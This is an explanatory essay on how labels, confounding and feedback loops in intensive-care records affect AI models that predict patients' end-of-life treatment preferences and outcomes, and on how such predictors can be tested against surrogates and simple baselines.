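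Loewenstein and Ubel distinguish experience utility, which is how good people feel, from decision utility, which is how much an outcome counts in their choices. They asked colostomy patients how much time they would give up to have normal bowels if they had ten years left to live. The median answer was 18 months, although the patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. In an older study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

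The difference could change a treatment decision. Giving up 18 months out of 120 implies a value of 0.85 for life with a colostomy. Suppose a new operation would avoid the colostomy but carries a 10% risk of death, while the standard operation carries none. By the patients' valuation, the new operation is worth 0.90 and the standard one 0.85, so they should take the risk. A model trained on mood would assign no benefit to avoiding a colostomy and would recommend the standard operation.

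Researchers tested whether people would choose differently if they knew how well they would adapt to a disability. They asked people to recall good and bad events in their lives and think about how their feelings had faded. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But the exercise made no significant difference to how much lifespan they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. Correcting a mistaken belief about CPR may well change people's choices, but correcting their beliefs about future happiness apparently didn't in this experiment. Loewenstein and Ubel think this is because people also care about things other than mood, such as meaning and what they are able to do.

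People also care how they die, but nobody can rate that afterwards, so a model trained on survivors' ratings would give the last month of life no weight. In another experiment that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people compared patients who died at 70 after a month in intensive care, with better or worse pain control, family support and control over their treatment. Three-quarters would shorten a healthy life for better care in at least one scenario. When all three improved, the median person would give up 8.3 months of life for a better final month.

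The data on the treatment itself also lack the views of patients who die. Suppose 100 people go on life support, 40 die, and 54 of the 60 survivors say they are glad they had it. The model learns from labels that are 90% favourable. If all 100 could have answered, the favourable share might have been anywhere from 54% to 94%.

### Regret and hindsight

Regret looks like a better label than mood because it is about the decision itself. A patient can feel well and still regret having an operation.

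But regret depends heavily on luck. If ten people accept an operation that succeeds nine times out of ten, the one for whom it fails may regret it bitterly, although she chose as sensibly as the others. Hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe, once they know an outcome, that they expected it all along, adds to the problem. Balch and colleagues, in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, warn that this bias affects the preferences survivors report, citing a 2016 systematic review of decision regret by Becerra Pérez and colleagues. A man who recovers after a month on a ventilator may sincerely say that he would always have chosen it, even if he told his wife the opposite beforehand, so his statement, though good evidence of what he thinks now, is weak evidence of what he would have said then.

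Regret labels also favour refusing life-saving treatment, because a patient who refuses a ventilator and dies cannot regret it, while one who accepts it and survives with severe disability can. A model trained to minimise recorded regret would therefore learn that refusal is safe. Training on whether patients are glad to be alive has the opposite effect, since only people who received treatment and survived can say so. Developers could choose either label in good faith, and models trained on the same hospital's patients could give opposite recommendations.

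### The authority of the earlier decision

The best-known defence of earlier wishes comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he compares two reasons for letting people make their own decisions. One, the "evidentiary" view, is that people usually know best what is good for them. Dworkin accepts that this gives little support to an advance instruction about dementia, since people are poor judges of their interests in circumstances they have never experienced. The dialysis study is the sort of evidence that would worry someone who held this view.

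Dworkin rejects the view that autonomy matters because people generally know their own interests best, since we also respect choices that people know are against their interests. We let smokers smoke even when they wish they didn't, and we let a patient refuse treatment so that someone else can have it. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. On this "integrity" view, a competent person is entitled to decide what happens to her after she loses capacity, even if she is wrong about how she will feel then. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

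Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. If he begs after an accident has left him deranged, Dworkin thinks they should withhold it. Although the man wants the blood, he no longer has the capacity to cancel his earlier decision.

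Dworkin's view favours training on preference labels, specifically the last ones a patient gave while competent. Her later happiness, and any requests she made after losing capacity, have no authority. A single survey answer is probably a poor label, because Dworkin is concerned with how a decision fits into the life a person is trying to lead. A model that had learned her lasting commitments would therefore suit his view better than one that had learned her answer to a survey question about CPR.

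### The claims of the present patient

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that doctors should give much more weight to a patient's present interests. Her dispute with Dworkin centres on Margo, a woman with dementia who seems to enjoy her life. Suppose Margo had signed a directive, while competent, refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and she now gets pneumonia. Dworkin would follow the directive. Dresser objects that people who write such directives can't know what dementia will be like for them, and that Margo's interests now shouldn't give way to values she no longer holds.

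The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related argument that a treatment decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so it is unclear why her past interests should control it. Dworkin could reply that people often care about what happens after they can no longer notice, which is why they write wills. But the comparison with wills is weak because Margo has an interest in living that competes with her earlier wishes, while a dead person has no competing interest in the property he leaves.

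Other critics attack the idea of precedent autonomy itself. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting people's autonomy means honouring only desires they still have. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some right to make their own choices because choosing gives them a sense of liberty. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* contends that a directive loses authority if the patient has only a weak psychological connection to the person who signed it. Dworkin believes that a person's identity survives even severe dementia, and admits that many of his conclusions would fail if it didn't.

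*Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* defends Dworkin and argues that better ways of recording and interpreting directives would meet many of Dresser's concerns. For example, a form could include the question "If you had dementia and seemed happy, would you still want us to withhold treatment?" A "yes" from Margo would show that she had considered her current situation. It would be a far better preference label than a general refusal, but the objection that she now wants to live would remain.

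Dresser's position supports using outcome labels that describe the patient's present experience, such as comfort, pleasure and distress. Many patients with advanced dementia couldn't fill in a questionnaire, so relatives or staff would have to record how they seemed. The position is less useful for S, the woman in a persistent vegetative state, because she has no present experience to label.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a patient's present wishes keep their authority as long as the patient can still value things, even if she is too confused to act on those values herself. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease may no longer care about the independence she once valued, but still care deeply about her family. On this view, builders should collect preference labels from patients with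 dementia about what matters to them now, and use outcome labels to work out which treatment would serve it, because a survey of healthy adults could not supply either kind of label.

### Experiences that change what people value

The American philosopher L. A. Paul questions whether the earlier person could have made an informed choice. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she considers experiences, such as having a child, that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Before such an experience, a person can't work out its value to her by imagining it. She can't simply defer to her future self either, because the choice will help to create that self's values.

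The expected-utility formula would then have no u(*o*) for the most important outcome. Martin would have given −0.6 to something he couldn't yet understand, and the −0.3 he might give later would come from values he doesn't yet have. Earp and colleagues recognise this as a problem for any preference predictor. They write that even if a patient recovers and can answer, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, and in some cases it may be unclear whether she is still the same person.

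Evidence from other patients can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. Someone about to start dialysis can learn that most patients in one study felt fairly good most of the time, but she still won't know whether she would become someone who is content with that life, or whether she wants to become that person.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. The answer could serve as a preference label. A researcher could ask Martin whether he would want doctors to keep him alive long enough to see if he adapted, and promise to stop treatment if he didn't. He might agree, even though he values the disability at −0.6, because the promise limits how long he would have to endure it. But he would also have to say who should judge whether he had adapted, and by which values. When asked, he might consider becoming a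 cheerful man with severe cognitive disability a reason to stop treatment, but he might disagree once he was living that way.

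## How past treatment decisions distort the records used for training

Martin could adapt to a disability only if he survived, so doctors also need to know what life support is likely to do for him. They can look at the records of earlier patients, but each record shows only what followed the treatment that patient received. If a patient received comfort care and died, her record doesn't show what would have happened on a ventilator. A model can estimate that only from patients who were put on ventilators, which assumes that they were similar to her in everything that affects the outcome.

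Records of past treatment are often distorted by confounding, which happens when something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, making the treatment look better or worse than it is. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Cheng, Ye and Wei, 2026) used the records of 6,842 patients with strokes, head injuries and other acute brain conditions at a Boston hospital. In its data, 24.9% of the patients who were on a ventilator during their first day in intensive care died in hospital, compared with 7.4% of the others. The gap exists because doctors ventilate patients who are deeply unconscious or struggling to breathe, and those patients are more likely to die anyway.

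Confounding does little harm if the model only forecasts deaths, because patients on ventilators are more likely to die. It becomes dangerous when someone uses the forecast to choose a treatment, since removing the ventilator would appear to cut the risk of death by more than two-thirds. Developers can reduce the problem by comparing patients with the same coma score, blood pressure and other recorded measurements, but they can't adjust for what the hospital didn't record. The comparison is still unfair if a doctor ventilated one patient for looking exhausted and nobody wrote that down.

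### When doctors withdraw life support

Withdrawal of life support is a harder case because the decision usually determines the outcome. According to *Burying our mistakes*, a 2020 paper on prognosis after severe brain injury, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing treatment.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with brain injuries, doctors withdraw life support from 60, who all die, and continue it for 40, of whom 10 recover and 30 die. The records show 90% mortality. If 9 of the 60 would have recovered with continued life support, then mortality with continued support for everyone would have been 81%, and the chance of recovery 19%, nearly twice the 10% in the records. Nothing in the records identifies those nine patients. Based on the records alone, mortality with continued support for everyone could be anywhere from 30%, if all 60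 would have recovered, to 90%, if none would have.

A model trained on these records gives the next such patient a 10% chance of recovery. Her family hears 10% instead of 19% and is more likely to agree to withdraw support. Suppose doctors now withdraw support from 80 of the next 100 similar patients, and a quarter of the remaining 20 recover, as before. Five of the 100 recover, so the records show 95% mortality, and a retrained model puts the chance of recovery at 5%. The injuries are no worse than before, and 19 in 100 would still recover with continued support. But anyone who checked the first model against the new deaths would conclude that its estimate had been slightly too high.

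*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same cycle with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In the paper's hypothetical hospital, doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors don't offer it and the patient dies. After five years of such decisions, the developers retrain the model, and it predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the hospital can't find out because none of them received it.

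Conversely, a model that helps patients can seem to get worse after a hospital adopts it. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure doesn't drop, the warning looks like a false alarm.

A harmful model can even seem to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a medical centre reserves a cancer therapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the therapy and do worse than before. The gap between the two groups widens, which makes it easier for the model to tell them apart. Its AUC therefore rises, and the centre's routine accuracy check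 would show an improvement despite the harm.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* applies the argument to brain monitoring after injury. When a test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and doctors then withdraw treatment, the patient dies and the prediction is recorded as correct. Developers who use those data to refine the test will train the mistake into the next version.

#### How many patients might have recovered

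Nobody can observe the real equivalent of the nine patients, but Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to estimate it. They studied 2,391 people who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died either after doctors withdrew life support or from organ failure or another arrest to which unrecorded limits on treatment might have contributed. A small group drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each of these cases, and each member independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

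In 63.8% of these cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, the threshold that Elmer and colleagues treated as clinically relevant. All the experts did so in 15.9% of cases. The typical estimate was below 1%, and in 85.8% of cases every expert put the chance below 10%. Nine in 60 is therefore probably too high for this hospital. But the experts knew that the patients had died, and their expectations were presumably based on earlier patients whose doctors had also withdrawn support.

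The timing suggests that doctors made some decisions too early. A quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis happened within 37 hours of the arrest, when more than half of the patients who eventually did well had not yet woken.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their model has this problem. It predicted deaths fairly well among 5,236 patients from other US hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.801. But neither database recorded withdrawal of treatment consistently enough to separate deaths that followed withdrawal from deaths despite full treatment, so the model may partly reproduce doctors' past decisions to stop. Age and depth of coma were among its strongest predictors, and doctors use both when deciding whether to continue treatment. Testing the model at other hospitals can't rule this out if doctors there stop treatment for the same reasons. In the other hospitals, 69.7%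 of the patients it flagged as high-risk at the chosen cut-off survived. Cheng and colleagues say that nobody should use its output alone to justify withdrawing treatment.

### Outcome labels can contain preferences

Doctors' forecasts are only one influence on decisions to withdraw life support. Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, reviewed 81 studies of adults with severe brain injuries. Older patients were consistently more likely to have support withdrawn, typically by 2% to 6% for each extra year of age. In one study, age predicted early withdrawal better than injury severity. Most of the studies that examined race found more withdrawals among white patients. Rates also varied with the doctor's specialty, the type of hospital and the country. One international study found rates from 10% in Australia to 28% in Chile.

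A model trained on these deaths could learn that being white makes a brain injury more lethal. Some of the difference may reflect what patients wanted, since Abboud and colleagues cite evidence that African Americans tend to prefer more aggressive treatment near the end of life. They also mention distrust of the health system, which could make families less willing to accept a bleak prognosis. The death records don't show how much each factor contributed.

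Other withdrawals of life support followed patients' wishes. Thirteen of the 81 studies identified formal directives, including do-not-resuscitate orders, as an influence. In one of them, patients with an existing order had about three times the odds of having life support withdrawn, although the estimate was very uncertain. When such a patient dies, the outcome label "died in hospital" partly reflects the patient's preference.

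This can mislead the families of patients who want something different. Ruth and Martin each have a 70% chance of surviving on life support. Suppose half the patients with their condition share Martin's values, refuse life support and die. Then only 35% of the whole group survive, and a model that ignores treatment will give Ruth's family that figure. It is half her chance on life support, because other patients didn't want to live with a disability that she would accept.

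It also causes trouble for methods that learn probabilities from outcomes and utilities from preferences, because the refusals have already lowered the estimated chances of survival. Martin's dislike of disability would count twice, once in the forecast and again in his utilities. Including who received life support in the model's data would fix this example, since 70% of those patients survived. But that works only if the people who refused had the same medical prospects as those who accepted.

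### Recorded choices depend on the doctor and the hospital

Past clinical decisions also distort preference labels taken from hospital records. A resuscitation order is supposed to record what the patient wants, but it also depends on whether anyone discussed it with them, and who. Hospital staff generally attempt resuscitation unless an order forbids it, so patients listed as "full code", the status that permits resuscitation, include some who chose it and some who were never asked.

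Some doctors are much more willing than others to write an order against resuscitation. In a survey that Abboud and colleagues describe, doctors with training in end-of-life care were more likely to write one, while those with less exposure to the subject tended to favour full code or act cautiously for fear of legal trouble. A model trained on their patients' charts would partly learn which doctors had that training. Sometimes someone else makes the decision for the patient. In one case in the review, a man was awake but unable to communicate after a brain haemorrhage, and his estranged brother signed the order to honour wishes the man had expressed earlier. A data set containing only the order wouldn't show how well the brother knew those wishes.

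Doctors may not follow their own reading of a patient's wishes. In another survey in the review, neurologists considered a case in which a written directive supported withdrawing life-sustaining treatment but the patient's spouse was unsure. Seven per cent thought the patient would not want treatment but chose to provide it, while 4% thought the patient would want it but chose to withdraw it. For these small minorities, a label based on the treatment would record the opposite of what the doctor believed the patient wanted.

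Records of treatment choices also omit options that were never offered. If a survival model places a stem-cell transplant patient below the cut-off for ECMO, she can't choose it, and her chart will show only that she had comfort care. A preference model trained on such charts could wrongly learn that people like her don't want ECMO. Bed shortages can have a similar effect.

### When cost stood in for need

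A commercial tool that used healthcare cost to measure medical need is the standard historical case of a convenient label replacing the intended one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme of extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

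If the scores had tracked illness equally well in both groups, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who automatically qualified, instead of 17.7%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

The case is now a standard argument for comparing several labels before choosing one. That comparison was possible for medical need because the health system also held diagnoses and test results. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* cites the study but argues that the same approach can fail for patients whose life support was withdrawn, because no record shows whether they would have recovered.

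### Randomised data

Random assignment is the best protection against confounding because it keeps sicker patients from systematically ending up in one group, but it doesn't control what doctors decide afterwards. *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article* (Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a reanalysis of ALPS, a trial of two heart-rhythm drugs for cardiac arrest outside hospital. Doctors withdrew life support from 14.0% of the patients given amiodarone, 14.5% of those given lidocaine and 10.8% of those given a placebo. Among patients who reached hospital, nearly 94% of those whose life support was withdrawn died, compared with 28% of the rest.

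In the usual analysis, neither drug significantly improved survival. When the researchers tried other assumptions about what would have happened without withdrawal, the estimated benefits were consistently larger, especially for amiodarone. This shows that even a double-blind trial can produce outcome labels that depend on later decisions, though it doesn't prove that amiodarone works.

Researchers can set rules about when doctors may withdraw life support, though they can't reasonably choose at random whose to withdraw. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial in cardiac-arrest patients, forbids withdrawal for a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment, done if the patient is still unconscious after 72 hours. The assessing doctor doesn't know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Doctors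 may withdraw support earlier for a few specified reasons, such as a newly discovered advance directive. Waiting should save some patients who wake late, but the records still won't show whether patients whose support is withdrawn after the assessment would have recovered.

Another source of records is hospitals that rarely withdraw life support. *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome* comes from a hospital in Seoul that withdraws it only for organ donation. No donations took place during the study, so no death followed a withdrawal. Such records are valuable, but Elmer and colleagues warn that doctors who expect a patient to die may still treat her less intensively.

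### Excluding or reweighting patients

Developers who can't get better data sometimes leave out everyone whose support was withdrawn. In the 100-patient example, that leaves 40 patients, of whom 75% died. This mortality rate is too optimistic because doctors had continued treatment for the patients with better prospects. The model is also hard to apply, because when a new patient arrives, nobody knows yet whether she will belong to the group it learned from.

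Reweighting tries to correct this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment continued although doctors usually stopped for people like them. Suppose the hospital had recorded whether each patient's brain scan was better or worse:

| Scan | Patients | Support withdrawn | Support continued | Recovered | Weight for each continued patient | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 30 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
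| Worse | 70 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |

The weighted total is 19 recoveries in 100, or 81% mortality. This is correct because the example assumes that, among patients with similar scans, those who had support withdrawn would have done as well as those who continued. If doctors had noticed something beyond the scans and withdrawn support only from hopeless cases, the true mortality would have been 90%, but reweighting would still have given 81%. The method also requires that some patients with each kind of scan continued support, because otherwise there would be nobody to reweight. The cardiac-arrest data behind *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* met neither requirement.

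That study compared ten ways of handling the missing outcomes. The models performed almost equally well for patients with known outcomes, with AUCs from 0.921 to 0.927, but their predictions differed widely for patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support. A model trained on the assumption that every withdrawal was correct gave 52.0% of these patients a chance of recovery of 1% or less, a level at which doctors often consider stopping life support. Excluding these patients from training lowered the share to 30.1%, and using the most optimistic expert's estimate as the label lowered it to 0.6%. For 19.6% of the patients, at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%.

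Expert estimates don't remove the difficulty. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on known outcomes for 1,068 patients and on expert estimates for another 1,429. They could vary how closely a model matched the experts' estimates. They measured accuracy on the known outcomes with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (lower is better).

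| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The AUROC barely changed, because it depends only on the order of the predictions, but the probabilities themselves changed greatly. The model that matched the experts' estimates most closely gave patients with known outcomes such low chances of recovery that predicting the group's actual recovery rate of 68% for every one of them would have produced a much better Brier score, 0.218. Shen and colleagues present this as a trade-off that developers must make openly. It is hard to see how developers could choose well, since matching the experts' estimates helps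 only if the experts were right.

Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, a milder correction for feedback loops, though they accept that this leaves the model less to learn from. It could stop a model from learning to repeat its own mistakes, but the doctors' earlier mistakes would remain in the records. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that predict the outcome under each specified treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. This is the right quantity to estimate for a treatment decision, but estimating it from ordinary records requires the same assumptions as reweighting.

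### Recording why treatment stopped

Recording the reason for each withdrawal of life support would be an easier improvement. The registry that Shen and colleagues used recorded these reasons, so they could exclude 337 patients who had died after doctors withdrew support for non-neurological reasons, such as an advance directive. Cheng and colleagues couldn't do the same. Santos-Miranda and colleagues want future trials to record the timing of each withdrawal, the reason for it, the prognosis at that point, and what the patient and family wanted.

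Hospitals should also record treatments that doctors decided not to start, because these are easy to miss in a database that lists only what staff did. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* found that withholding and withdrawing treatment involved different kinds of patients and somewhat different reasons. The brain injury was the main reason for withdrawing treatment, while other injuries and existing illnesses played a larger part in decisions to withhold it.

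The reasons for a treatment decision will often mix the patient's wishes with a doctor's forecast. A daughter may say that her father wouldn't want to live like this because a doctor has just told her that he will never wake. If the doctor was wrong, recording the reason as "patient's wishes" is misleading, so the record should include the forecast she heard as well as her answer.

Even a complete record of why a patient refused treatment can't show what would have happened with it, but it can keep developers from inventing that outcome. If Martin's chart records that he refused life support because he feared severe disability, developers can enter the refusal as a preference label and leave his outcome on life support blank. If the chart shows only that he died, they will probably train the model on his death as if it had happened on life support.

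## How to test whether a model follows a patient's values

Researchers can't directly check a prediction about an unconscious patient's wishes. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that Ms. P would accept dialysis. To score that prediction, researchers would need her decision, and she can't make one. Similarly, nobody can observe how Martin would have fared on the life support he refused.

Earp and colleagues give four reasons why nobody can confirm a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would want. There may be no record of what she wanted. She can't answer now. If she dies or never regains capacity, nobody can ask her later. If she does recover, the illness may have changed what she wants. They add that this problem affects every other way of deciding for her, including asking her children. Researchers therefore need a substitute for her answer, and Earp and colleagues propose two.

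### Substitutes for the missing answer

Tests usually use hypothetical scenarios instead of real decisions, as in the studies of surrogates' accuracy. This allows a fair comparison between a model and a patient's relatives, because both have to predict the same answers. But it can't show whether people would decide the same way once they were ill.

The score also depends on which scenarios researchers choose. Surrogates were right 68% of the time in the 2006 review, but 78.4% of the time in the subset of scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues used to test a simple prediction rule. The researchers suspect that this subset was easier because many of its scenarios involved the patient's current health or familiar things such as comas and CPR. A developer who tested a model only on easy scenarios and compared its score with the 68% could claim an improvement of about ten points even if the model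 were no more accurate than surrogates.

The other substitute is to question people shortly before they lose capacity. Suppose a man is about to have major heart surgery and may spend days unconscious on a ventilator. Researchers could give the model only information from before the week of the surgery, ask him the evening before the operation what he would want if things went badly, and ask again after he recovers. His first answer is more realistic than a survey response because he may soon need it. Comparing the two answers shows how much his view has changed.

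This works only when the incapacity can be foreseen. S, who had a cardiac arrest at 26, would not have been in such a study. Earp and colleagues would also include people found afterwards to have answered questions shortly before losing capacity, which could add a few patients like her.

A language model's answer may also depend on the question's wording. Earp and colleagues cite a critic, Sharadin, who notes that a prompt's politeness or word choice can substantially change a model's performance. Researchers should therefore test each case with several wordings and report how often the prediction changes. If adding the word "please" changes the prediction for Ms. P, her family shouldn't rely on it.

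### What a model that knows nothing would score

Always predicting "yes" to resuscitation would be right for 65.2% of the older Swiss adults whose answers Meier and colleagues analysed. The best model in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* was right 70.6% of the time. If the same share of that study's participants wanted resuscitation, the model was right for about five more patients in every hundred than always predicting "yes" would have been.

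That share could be different in the model's data, though, which came from 1,811 people, while the 65.2% comes from 1,469 and is weighted to represent the population. Another analysis of the same survey found that 58.6% wanted resuscitation, which would make the gain 12 points. Depending on which figure is closer, the model avoided roughly 16% to 29% of the mistakes that "yes for everyone" would make. The 70.6% is best reported with the share of "yes" answers among those 1,811 participants.

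A slightly better baseline gives the most common answer for each situation. The rule that Shalowitz and colleagues tested predicts that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. The rule uses no information about the individual patient, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the surrogates.

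In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) asked healthy people aged 65 and over about four treatments in nine imagined illnesses, three times over two years. Predicting that each person would give the majority's answer was more accurate than asking that person's surrogate, whether or not the prediction also used details such as age and gender. But the majority's answers had changed after two years. Four of the 27 predictions no longer met the researchers' threshold for inclusion, five new ones did, and every change was towards refusing treatment.

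A personalised predictor should be more accurate than both surrogates and the majority's answer to the same question in a recent survey. Reporting kappa also helps, because it corrects for chance agreement. In the randomised trial *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, kappa was below zero, meaning less agreement than expected by chance, on five of 12 questions for the 29 patient-surrogate pairs who were about to have the discussion.

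### Consistency as a ceiling

If a person's answers change from week to week, that limits how accurately anyone can predict them. Researchers estimate this limit by asking the same people the same questions twice. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people in Granada answered questions about six illnesses, and 86% of them had not changed their preferences 18 months later.

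A model could exceed 86% accuracy even if people give the same answer twice only 86% of the time. Suppose each person has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 7.5% of the time. Two answers from the same person will then agree 86% of the time, because either answer can differ from the settled view. A model that knew everyone's settled view would be right 92.5% of the time, because it would be wrong only when the answer it was predicting differed from that view.

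The ceiling also depends on the question and the time between interviews. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises research by Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and others. Of the people who first rated states such as coma or constant severe pain as worse than death, a quarter to a third later rated them as better than death. Judgements changed more when the interviews were further apart. A predictor tested on those ratings would have a much lower ceiling than one tested on the answers in Granada.

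### Why richer personas miss the individual

Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind tested a language model that used two-hour interviews. They got their figure of about 85% by dividing the model's accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows how such a score can mislead. It re-examines another data set, in which 2,058 Americans answered over 500 questions. The language model scored 89.0% on this measure, while predicting the average answer to each question for everybody scored 92.6%.

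Ahn and colleagues likewise found that the average answer beat the language model in all four data sets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They also reviewed 52 studies that used language models to stand in for people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six used the average answer as a baseline.

To test whether a model's predictions captured anything specific to an individual, the researchers subtracted the average answer from both the person's real answer and the prediction. If the average is 60 out of 100 and Ruth answers 80, the model has to predict her extra 20. They then calculated how much of the variation in the real differences the predicted differences explained. The table shows the results for one data set, in which GPT-4.1 received increasingly detailed descriptions, or personas, of 1,728 people.

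| Information used | Share of individual differences explained |
|---|---|
| None about the person | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 2.19% |
| Full record of earlier surveys | 4.44% |
| Same full record, with a simple regression instead of a language model | 9.00% |

More detail helped, but 4.44% is still very little. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to each question, while the language model was given none. A survey like the one Rid and Wendler proposed would supply those answers.

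People's inconsistency explains only part of the failure. When people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61.2% of the variation in their differences from the average was stable. Most of this stable part was specific to the question. Someone may like jazz more than most people and coriander less, and you couldn't tell either from a general description of her. The language model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

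This weakens the case for learning a patient's medical wishes from her emails. Fine-tuning, which the P4 would rely on, made the results worse in both data sets where Ahn and colleagues could compare models before and after it. However, those developers had fine-tuned one model on many people's answers, not on one person's, as the P4's builders would. The questions also came from general surveys, not intensive care. The language model did much better on ten questions about policies people support than on the others, so a P4 might do reasonably well on topics that the patient's records cover. Asking her directly about ventilators and disability would be the obvious way to make sure her records cover those topics.

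### Calibration and the two kinds of mistake

A percentage is useful to Ms. P's family only if it is calibrated, so that a prediction of 70% is right for about 70 patients in 100. *Beyond discrimination*, a commentary on a score for predicting who will respond to electroconvulsive therapy, lists three checks that reporting guidance recommends: comparing the average prediction with the overall rate, using the calibration slope to see whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, and graphing predictions against what happened. A model that outputs 65% for everyone could pass the first check while giving Ruth and Martin the same prediction, so researchers also have to check whether it ranks people correctly.

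Accuracy also counts two different mistakes equally: giving treatment to someone who would refuse it, and withholding it from someone who would want it. Suppose 65 of 100 patients want resuscitation and 35 don't. Two models are each right about 70 patients but make different mistakes. The last column shows the total harm if wrongly withholding treatment is three times as bad as wrongly giving it.

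| Rule | Correct | Wrongly treated | Wrongly left untreated | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 65 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Model A | 70 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| Model B | 70 | 5 | 25 | 80 |

Both models are more accurate than answering "yes" for every patient, but both also do more harm. Model A is better than answering "yes" for every patient only if wrongly withholding treatment is less than twice as bad as wrongly giving it.

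The relative harm also determines how doctors should use a probability. If wrongly withholding treatment is *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it, and the patient has a probability *p* of wanting treatment, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from treating and *k* × *p* from not treating. Doctors should treat if *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*), which is 50% when the mistakes are equally bad and 25% when *k* is 3. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. When *k* is 3, a model that outputs 20% for patients whose true chance is 40% would lead doctors to withhold treatment they should give.

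People will disagree about *k*. One reason to set it above 1 is that death is permanent, while doctors can often withdraw a treatment that turns out to be unwanted. But Martin might survive with a disability he considers worse than death and no longer need any treatment that doctors could withdraw. Researchers should therefore publish the two counts separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

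A related method, decision curve analysis, compares using a model to decide whom to treat with treating everyone or treating no one, across a range of thresholds. Cheng and colleagues used it on their model of deaths in neurological intensive care and found a potential benefit. They warn that the analysis didn't account for the particular harm of wrongly predicting death, which could lead doctors to give up too early.

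How accurate a predictor needs to be depends on what it would replace. Earp and colleagues originally wrote that a P4 need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Critics replied that this ignored the cost of building it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a P4 meant to question surrogates or settle their disputes should demonstrably outperform them. Earp and colleagues now agree that a large gain in accuracy would make the best case for the P4, but they still think one as accurate as surrogates could help patients who have no surrogate. But in a cardiac arrest those patients are resuscitated by default, so the predictor would have to do less harm than answering "yes" for everyone, which neither model in the table does.

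### Whether models act on stated values

Researchers can also test general medical chatbots by telling them the patient's values and seeing whether the advice changes. Ruth and Martin have the same medical facts but different values, so a system that follows patients' values should advise them differently.

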